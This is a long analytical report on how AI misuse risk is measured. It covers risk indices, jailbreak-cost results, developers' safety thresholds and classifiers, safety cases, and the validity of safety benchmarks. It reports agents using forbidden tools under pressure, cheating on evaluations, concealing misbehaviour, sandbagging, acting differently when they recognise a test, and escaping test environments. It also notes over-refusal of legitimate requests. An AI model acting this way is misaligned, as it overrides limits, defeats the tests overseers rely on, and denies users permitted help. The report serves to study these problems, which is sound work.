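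The product becomes very sensitive to errors when safety scores are high. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the shortfall and therefore the product. On a refusal set the size of BioTIER's, with 398 harmful requests, that rise is a difference of about four answers, which a slightly more lenient grader could produce.

When capability rises and safety stays the same, both formulas show more risk. The choice of formula therefore doesn't affect Concordia AI's finding about reasoning models, or the result for chemistry, where knowledge rose slowly and refusal rates stayed flat. The choice matters when both scores improve, as may have happened for misuse in early 2026.

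### A record describes the worst model

The rises of 31%, 38% and 17% are changes in a running record, which can never fall. Suppose nine of ten models have a risk index of 20 and the tenth has 50. A year later, nine new models have an index of 10 and a tenth has 60. The yearly average has fallen from 23 to 15, but the record has risen by 20%. Records also tend to rise when a monitor adds more models, just as the tallest of 50 people is usually taller than the tallest of ten.

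Some leading models can be much easier to jailbreak than others. In July 2026, FAR.AI searched four of them for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI infers that finding one would cost more than $14,200. A general claim that AI safeguards are falling behind would therefore be misleading about at least two of these four models.

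For misuse, though, the worst model matters more than it does for most products, because someone who wants help with a weapon can switch from a model that refuses to one that doesn't. FAR.AI makes this point about its own results. A government that wants to know what an attacker could obtain should therefore look at the record, while a customer choosing a model should look at that model's own index.

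Even for the government, a record can be out of date, because a model's old index still counts towards it after the company repairs the model's safeguards or withdraws the model. This makes sense for an open-weight model, because people may keep copies of the original. But if a model runs only on the developer's computers, the record may describe a danger that no longer exists.

### Scores with and without guardrails

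Monitors usually test models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. These tests can miss some of a company's safeguards, such as a system that closes accounts after suspicious requests. When this happens, the safety score is too low and the risk index too high. For open-weight models, the safety score can instead be too high and the risk index too low if the monitor tests a hosted version with filters that people who download the model don't have to run.

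Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that adaptive jailbreaks, which attackers adjust as they go, reduced this open-weight model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Adding guardrails, Concordia AI's term for protections around the model, improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

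A hypothetical example illustrates how this could affect an index. A model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 40 under attack would have a product index of 36. A guardrail that added 18.2 points to the safety score would reduce the index to about 25, and one that added 47.3 points would reduce it to about 8. Even the smaller change is a fall of 30%, about the same size as the year's rise in the record for cyberattacks. A monitor could therefore report a large rise or fall just by switching between set-ups.

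The assessment also compares the model with the version DeepSeek released in April 2026 and finds that safety had improved substantially overall. In manipulation, the hazardous capability had declined, because the newer model's covert manipulation attempts were easier to spot. The newer model was also much more likely to avoid persuasion on harmful topics, although it remained clearly behind the other models in the comparison. So in manipulation, at least, capability did not outrun safety between these two versions.

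DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the strongest open-weight and proprietary models that Concordia AI compared it with, in all five areas of the assessment. Concordia AI nevertheless warns that lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in use, particularly when people run the model without guardrails. The model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through a guarded API. With guardrails, it did at least as well as comparable open-weight models.

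DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and its payment did not depend on the results. Concordia AI also works with Z.AI, the developer of one of the comparison models. Staff from both organisations contributed to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). These ties are a reason to compare the scores with results from other testers, though they don't show that the scores are biased.

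### From index points to harm

Even with perfect measurements of both scores, researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give each. Equal weights are appropriate only if a point of capability does as much harm as a point of safety prevents. CAIS makes a similar assumption when it averages six tests, because an improvement on one test can cancel out an equally large decline in virology refusals, although the two may have very different consequences.

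An index that tracked harm would have to start from what happens when people try to misuse a model. In simplified form:

extra attacks = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × increase in each one's chance of success

Suppose 100 people a year try to get help with an attack, 15% of them get past the safeguards, and the help raises those people's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The model would add 100 × 0.15 × 0.002 = 0.03 successful attacks a year, or about one every 33 years. If a more capable model raised the chance of success by 2 percentage points, it would add 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. To keep the number of added attacks at the old level, the developer would have to reduce the share who get through from 15% to 1.5%.

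These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to obtain. A capability benchmark doesn't measure how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success. A 20-point gain might leave that chance unchanged if the attacker's main problem is getting materials, or raise it sharply if the model now supplies the one skill they lacked. A safety benchmark also doesn't measure the share of real attackers who get through, because some give up after one refusal and others try for weeks.

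Researchers have not agreed on how to estimate such quantities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed five research traditions, compared two leading approaches and held a workshop with 22 experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the resulting paper, lists open questions about what rigorous quantitative modelling of AI risk should look like. For now, readers learn more from a monitor that publishes the capability and safety scores separately, and states which safeguards were active, than from one that publishes only the combined index.

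## The view that safeguards scaled to capability hold risk down

A risk index counts every rise in dangerous capability against a model. The leading developers instead use capability results, such as virology test scores, to decide when a model needs stronger protection, not to forecast harm. Stricter safeguards have to be in place once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, or once the developer can no longer show that it is below that level. If this works, protection rises with capability, and the most capable models could be among the hardest to misuse. Concordia AI's results for 2025 partly fit that expectation, since the GPT and Claude models combined some of the highest capability scores with low risk indices.

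### How a test result leads to a safeguard

Developers publish their rules in documents that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, calls frontier AI safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger protection.

A developer first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a novice make a known pathogen. It then describes the abilities a model would need for that and tests for them. If a model has those abilities, the developer must apply matching safeguards, and it is supposed to wait if the safeguards aren't ready.

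Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal version as two linked thresholds, one for the risk and one for the control. In a hypothetical example, if a model outperforms half of expert virologists at troubleshooting, its filters must stop 99 of every 100 attacks in a fixed test. The developer would also have to explain why 99 is enough and set the risk threshold low enough to leave a margin for abilities that appear unexpectedly.

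The burden of proof matters as much as the thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so doubt counts in favour of more protection. In an example from outside the misuse domains, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway because of this doubt.

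### CB-1, CB-2, High and Critical

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's equivalent levels, High and Critical, come from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising that framework.

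| Threshold | What the model could do | What the developer plans or requires |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | filters, vetted exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for jailbreaks, security against theft of the model |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon | protections at least as strong as for CB-1, over a wider set of uses |
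| High (OpenAI) | give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | safeguards before release, security controls during development |
| Critical (OpenAI) | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human help | safeguards during development as well, whatever the release plans |

OpenAI measures the help at its High level against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares CB-2 with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines keep the threshold from rising as models improve. If developers compared each model only with last year's, every new one might add a little help and none would reach the threshold, even after the total had become large.

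The two CB rows show that Anthropic's promises scale only partly with capability. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends a higher standard at CB-2 than at CB-1, high enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Its own plan for CB-2 extends protections "at least as strong" as the CB-1 set to more uses, and adds work with policymakers on detecting threats early. The plan therefore commits the company to broader but not stronger protection, though the company may well do more than it has committed to.

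The thresholds also cover the risk domains unevenly. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for cyber operations, and its *Path to Astra* names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 policy left the matter undecided and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category, although Anthropic still tests for cyber skills. Of the nine developers with capability thresholds in METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind has a policy that covers manipulation. A model from any of the other eight could become far more manipulative without triggering anything under its developer's policy.

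### Layers that a test of the bare model misses

Most of the added protection against weapons requests comes from outside the model. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for four layers. The first is access controls, which let vetted partners work with looser restrictions. The second is classifiers, separate AI programs that check what a user types and what the model writes. The output classifier updates its score as the model writes, so the system can stop a reply partway through. The third is slower monitoring, in which a model that is cheap to run scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. The fourth is a response team that blocks newly discovered jailbreaks and retrains the classifiers on them.

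A benchmark that tests only the bare model measures none of this. Suppose 20 of every 100 attacks get past a model's own refusals, and a classifier, tested separately, misses 5 of every 100. If the two fail independently, one attack in 100 gets through both (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01), but the bare-model test still shows 20. If attacks that get past the model also tend to get past the classifier, up to five get through both. The benefit of a second layer therefore depends on how often it misses the same attacks as the first, and only a test of the whole system can measure that.

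Anthropic promises in its policy that its classifiers will be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", so their results serve as a floor. In early 2025, the company reported that 86% of a large set of machine-written jailbreak attempts worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers, and 4.4% worked with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7%. For a redesigned version in January 2026, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic and a much lower computing cost.

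These results are averages over attacks that the developer chose, and a patient human attacker may succeed at a very different rate. Developers also care about the figures for ordinary traffic, because a filter that annoyed one customer in ten would not be commercially viable.

OpenAI has published less specific information about the drawbacks of its safeguards. Constantin puts the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing, which is not directly comparable with the overhead of a filter on weapons questions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said that Astra's extra protections may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", but she did not say how often.

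Keeping safeguards ahead of attackers also requires a continual search for weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of matching the combined findings of those hundreds of people with an internal method. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as met in October. The company had built an automated attacker and compared its findings with those of the bounty programmes run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. This is progress in finding weaknesses, but it does not establish that fewer remain, and Anthropic judged the comparison itself.

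### Safety cases

A developer still has to argue that the risk is acceptable given the capability results and the safeguards, which is the purpose of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries.

Stelling and colleagues list the arguments that safety cases for advanced AI usually rest on: the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), other measures would prevent the harm even if it could (control), and the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). Safety cases against human misuse rely mainly on inability and control. A low score on a virology benchmark supports an inability argument, but as scores climb that argument fails and the developer has to rely on control. The virology score is then no longer evidence of safety, and the case depends on how well the safeguards perform. A developer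 can therefore accept that hazardous capability has risen sharply without accepting that residual risk has risen too.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is laid out in this style, though the part on high-stakes misalignment concerns models that misbehave on their own. It rests on eight main claims, some divided into smaller ones. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, based partly on experience with earlier models. An outsider can challenge any one of these without rebutting the whole report. However, the conclusions use phrases such as "somewhat likely", so two readers may accept the same claim with quite different probabilities in mind.

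OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On 28 September it proposed requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Full safety cases were a goal rather than part of the requirement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

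*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review the argument and that each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the argument in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement-learning stage, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and leave out deployment. They mainly defend against agents that escape or cheat, and offer little evidence about whether safeguards would stop a customer who wants help with a poison.

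By November OpenAI had gone further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. It cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of waiting until a model meets its standards.

### Developers as their own judges

Critics object that the same company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Anterola and colleagues note that developers often use private internal tests, so outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed a line. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is compulsory only if the risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for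 automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. A model that crossed only CB-1 or CB-2 would not automatically require a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees parts of Anthropic's governance, can also ask for one.

Anthropic replies that such reviews have no established organisations or procedures yet, and that it is treating them as an experiment. Its rules exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing and let reviewers publish their disagreements. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in one outside check, METR questioned the method of the company's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

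Critics also complain that the thresholds are mostly qualitative. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave developers room to decide, after seeing the results, that a model falls just short. The threshold descriptions also change. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold in 2025 concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, while the current one concerns replacing scarce specialists. The company says it made its latest revision, in May 2026, to track the threat more closely. It defends flexible wording by arguing that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that a set list of controls is too rigid for abilities nobody has seen yet.

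Anterola and colleagues tried to replace qualitative descriptions of risk with numbers. They estimate expected harm per year from the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm each success does, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They multiply the result by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, lower for vetted users and can be higher for open-weight models. Suppose a model would add $100 million of expected harm a year through a public interface. If the factors were 0.2 for vetted access and 3 for open weights, both invented for this example, the expected harm would be $20 million with vetted access and $300 million with open weights. The capability score is the same in each case, so a threshold based on capability alone can't determine how much protection is needed.

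The method produces an illustrative figure for cyberattacks, using many inputs that the researchers chose themselves. They found the evidence on biology too thin to support a figure. Developers' vagueness about biological thresholds is therefore partly honest, because nobody has the data to set precise ones. But outsiders still can't tell when a developer has broken its own rule.

### The pledge to pause

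How well the trigger limits risk depends on what the developer does when safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks below acceptable levels. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

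Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies to a model whose only dangerous skill is helping with weapons.

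Anthropic argues in its defence that safety is a collective problem. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. The argument has some merit, because an attacker can use whichever model is least protected. But Anthropic can now treat a rival's progress as a reason to continue, which removes what made the original policy persuasive as a guarantee.

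Anthropic has recently been more cautious than the text requires. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. These decisions show that a developer can slow down without a binding pledge, but not that it would do so if a competitor were about to overtake it, which is the situation a pledge is for.

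### What outside graders measured

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from developers not adopting what others already do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. That is a serious gap for the threshold approach, because without a stated tolerance nobody can say whether a safeguard is strong enough.

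Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which they warn may not reflect practice. They also caution that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with excellent filters and a vague policy would score badly. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the policy that scored highest no longer applies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than policies. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

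Only four of the 37 indicators are sets of safety benchmark scores. Many of the others cover whistleblowing rules, published specifications and positions on regulation, which may make a company more trustworthy without stopping any misuse attempts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safety controls. This is a fair criticism, and it is also a problem for the threshold approach, which assumes that the developer can still add protection after release.

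Companies with similar grades on the index can differ in how well their models are protected. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale that runs to 4.3, yet when FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks in July, it found one cheaply for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

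## Whether safety scores agree with one another and carry over from tests to use

A risk index needs a safety score, and a safety case usually cites several. These scores are easiest to interpret if different safety tests measure the same property, and they are weak evidence about risk unless models behave in use much as they do in tests. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 check one or both assumptions.

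### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. Social scientists check this partly by comparing tests with one another. Tests of the same property should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different properties should give different results (discriminant validity).

Suppose a lifeguard school has two rescue tests in the pool and a written quiz about rescues. If the two pool tests rank candidates in nearly the same order, this suggests convergent validity. If the quiz ranks candidates much as a reading exam does, and quite differently from the pool tests, it lacks discriminant validity and probably measures reading. Two written quizzes might agree only because both are written, so researchers also need to check for the effects of format.

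Ren and colleagues correlated each safety test with general capability, which is a check of discriminant validity. Finding out whether safety tests agree with one another requires comparing their scores with each other.

### Fifty-six benchmarks, 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks on 53 open and closed models. They grouped the benchmarks by what the designers claimed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and calculated the rank correlation between every pair. They excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because the results depended too much on how models formatted their answers, which left 48.

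Capability tests with the same label ranked the models consistently, but safety tests often didn't. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the correlation between two tests with the same label was frequently close to zero or negative. A model near the top of one refusal test could be near the bottom of another. The findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

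The study supports part of the claim that safety scores reflect capability. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with rankings on other tests of the same property. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a social bias test, resembled scores on reasoning tests more than scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish.

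In refusal tests, models that declined more harmful requests also tended to decline more legitimate ones, which suggests that the scores partly measure a general tendency to refuse. A developer could raise such a score by making a model refuse more often, without making it more capable or better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format also predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers. Some of the disagreement between refusal tests may therefore come from differences in answer format.

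### Agent tests with different winners

Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety benchmark. They compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three tests. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent measures how well an agent resists instructions an attacker has planted in material it reads. R-Judge measures how well a model can tell safe from unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work. The table shows four of the models' scores, which run from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

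| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge, share of harmless records recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless records, because it labelled nearly all of them unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may be partly due to low capability, since that test counts a failed attempt at harm as safe.

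The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Wang and colleagues leave open whether there is a common safety factor, because 18 models are too few to find one or rule it out. They note that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* also found low agreement in a check of 12 models on four benchmarks.

Whether R-Judge restates capability depends on which of its figures a developer reports. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records recognised correlated at only 0.16. The official score, called F1, correlated at 0.76 and has another fault. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch them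 all and get

F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could to some extent tell the records apart.

AgentHarm provides the best evidence in this study against the claim that safety scores merely reflect capability. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. The estimate is uncertain (95% range 0.17 to 0.97). General knowledge itself had almost no correlation with jailbreak resistance in models from that period (0.08). The two tests overlap because both measure compliance with harmful requests, but tests of the same property should agree, and general knowledge doesn't explain this agreement.

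In a larger group of 41 models, the correlation between knowledge and jailbreak resistance was higher, at 0.34. Models with similar knowledge scores still differed considerably in jailbreak resistance from one developer to another, for reasons the study can't establish.

### Agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what 12 models would do if they had dangerous tools. In each of 979 scenarios, an agent gets a task in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources). The agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job, and it is explicitly warned about the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The safe tool always returns an error. The experimenters then send up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or lost revenue, and record whether the agent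 ever uses the forbidden tool.

On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with pressure. A model's safety score was the share of scenarios in which it never used the tool under pressure. This score had a correlation of about 0.10 with the model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely separate from this kind of safety.

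With only 12 models, the correlation is a rough estimate. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.50 to 0.64, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. The benchmark tests an agent's own choices, so a good score doesn't show that the model would refuse a person who wanted help with a weapon.

### Several dimensions or poor tests?

Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations between safety tests as evidence that the tests are badly made. They give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, which need not rise and fall together for the score to be useful. Safety may be similar. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and still obey instructions hidden in a web page, and a test of each would measure something real.

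Random error could produce the same low figures. If two properties have a true correlation of 0.6 but half the variation in each test's scores is noise, the observed correlation will be only about 0.3. These studies certainly contain some noise. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and the two halves of their blackmail and leaking test agreed only moderately (0.70).

Comparisons of narrower tests help distinguish between these explanations. AgentHarm scores agreed with scores on the jailbreak test, and the three jailbreak tests in Ren and colleagues' data agreed with one another. Tests therefore seem able to measure compliance with harmful requests, at least when they use similar methods. The weak agreement among the refusal tests that Desai and colleagues ran is harder to explain by differences in what the tests measure, because they are meant to measure much the same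 thing.

An average of unrelated safety scores can still be useful, as the Apgar score for newborns is, but whoever builds it has to justify which scores to include. An average meant to measure protection against misuse should plainly include jailbreak resistance but not a test of social bias.

### Small changes to a test

Even when a test measures a real property, its result may hold only under the test's conditions. Three models in PropensityBench looked almost equally safe until the experimenters applied pressure. The table shows how often each model used a forbidden tool, including when the experimenters gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its effects.

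| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |

The first column alone gives no reason to prefer one of these models over another. When the experimenters asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the 12 models answered "no" over 99% of the time on average, so a test of whether models know the rules would have missed the problem.

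The pressure was artificial, and few real agents have a safe tool that never works. The results show how much behaviour depends on circumstances, but not how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work.

### From tests to real conversations

A more direct check compares test results with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers graded the new model's real replies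 in the same way.

They compared this simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a standard test of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the actual rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The standard test correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of the 13 cases, about as often as chance would, while the simulation did so in 12.

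A new model can therefore score better than its predecessor on a developer's usual safety test and still produce more disallowed content once people use it. The evidence for this comes from a small number of cases, all involving one company's models. The standard test is also meant to find failures under difficult conditions, not to estimate how common they are. Yet developers and journalists who cite a better score as proof that a new model is safer in practice are using it to predict how the model will behave in use.

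Most of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted. Across all categories for that model, assuming that rates would stay the same worked about as well as the simulation. The study excluded traffic from businesses, programmers using the API and OpenAI's coding product. It was also designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and requests for serious help with a weapon may well be rarer than that.

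### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It tends to make safety scores too high, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test.

An experiment published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, shows how hard it is to tell whether test results carry over to use. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as lying or sabotage, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn said that some of the alignment training had at least doubled evaluation awareness.

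Suppose, for example, that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but does so in 10% of other cases. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 60%, measured misbehaviour falls from 8% to 4%, although the model behaves no better in use. Assuming o3 also never misbehaves when it suspects a test, greater awareness could explain all of its improvement only if the trained model recognised about 97% of the tests. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, but the scores alone are not enough to work out how much.

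Recognising a test and behaving differently because of it are separate things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines both in 37 open models and argues that developers need to specify which aspect of awareness they have measured. It describes benchmark scores as "optimistic upper bounds" when models change their behaviour for a test. In a later post, OpenAI acknowledged that awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3.

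A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of hazardous capability, which would again make it look safer than it is.

Evidence on newer models is hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it. METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated Sol in June, which makes it less convincing that Sol is worse at recognising tests.

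More realistic tests reduce evaluation awareness. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, its rate was close to the rate in real conversations and far lower than in traditional tests. But the simulation replays ordinary traffic, so it can't replace tests of rare and dangerous requests, which testers usually have to write themselves.

### Cheating on test tasks

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software.

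| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success overstates a model's capability at the intended task, while counting it as failure can understate that capability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. The three estimates of Sol's time horizon come from the same test runs, yet the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. A claim that capability is outrunning safety could therefore depend on how the tester treats cheating.

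In cyber tests, it is less obvious how to treat an agent that finds a flaw in the test environment, because finding one takes some of the skill the test is meant to measure. A few agents have gone further and left their test environments.

Cheating is also evidence about a model's safety, though it can be either reassuring or worrying. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggested the company would notice worse behaviour too. METR might worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour of this kind, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

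### Training on public test items

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in new models' training data. Yu and colleagues list this contamination among the problems that safety benchmarks should check for, but don't estimate the size of its effect.

Contamination makes a model look more dangerous on a test of hazardous knowledge. If a model would get 60% of unfamiliar questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, its expected score is 68% (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60). On a refusal test, contamination makes a model look safer, because the model may have learned to decline the published requests but not similar ones. The two errors would partly cancel out in a risk index that combined both tests, but a reader couldn't tell by how much.

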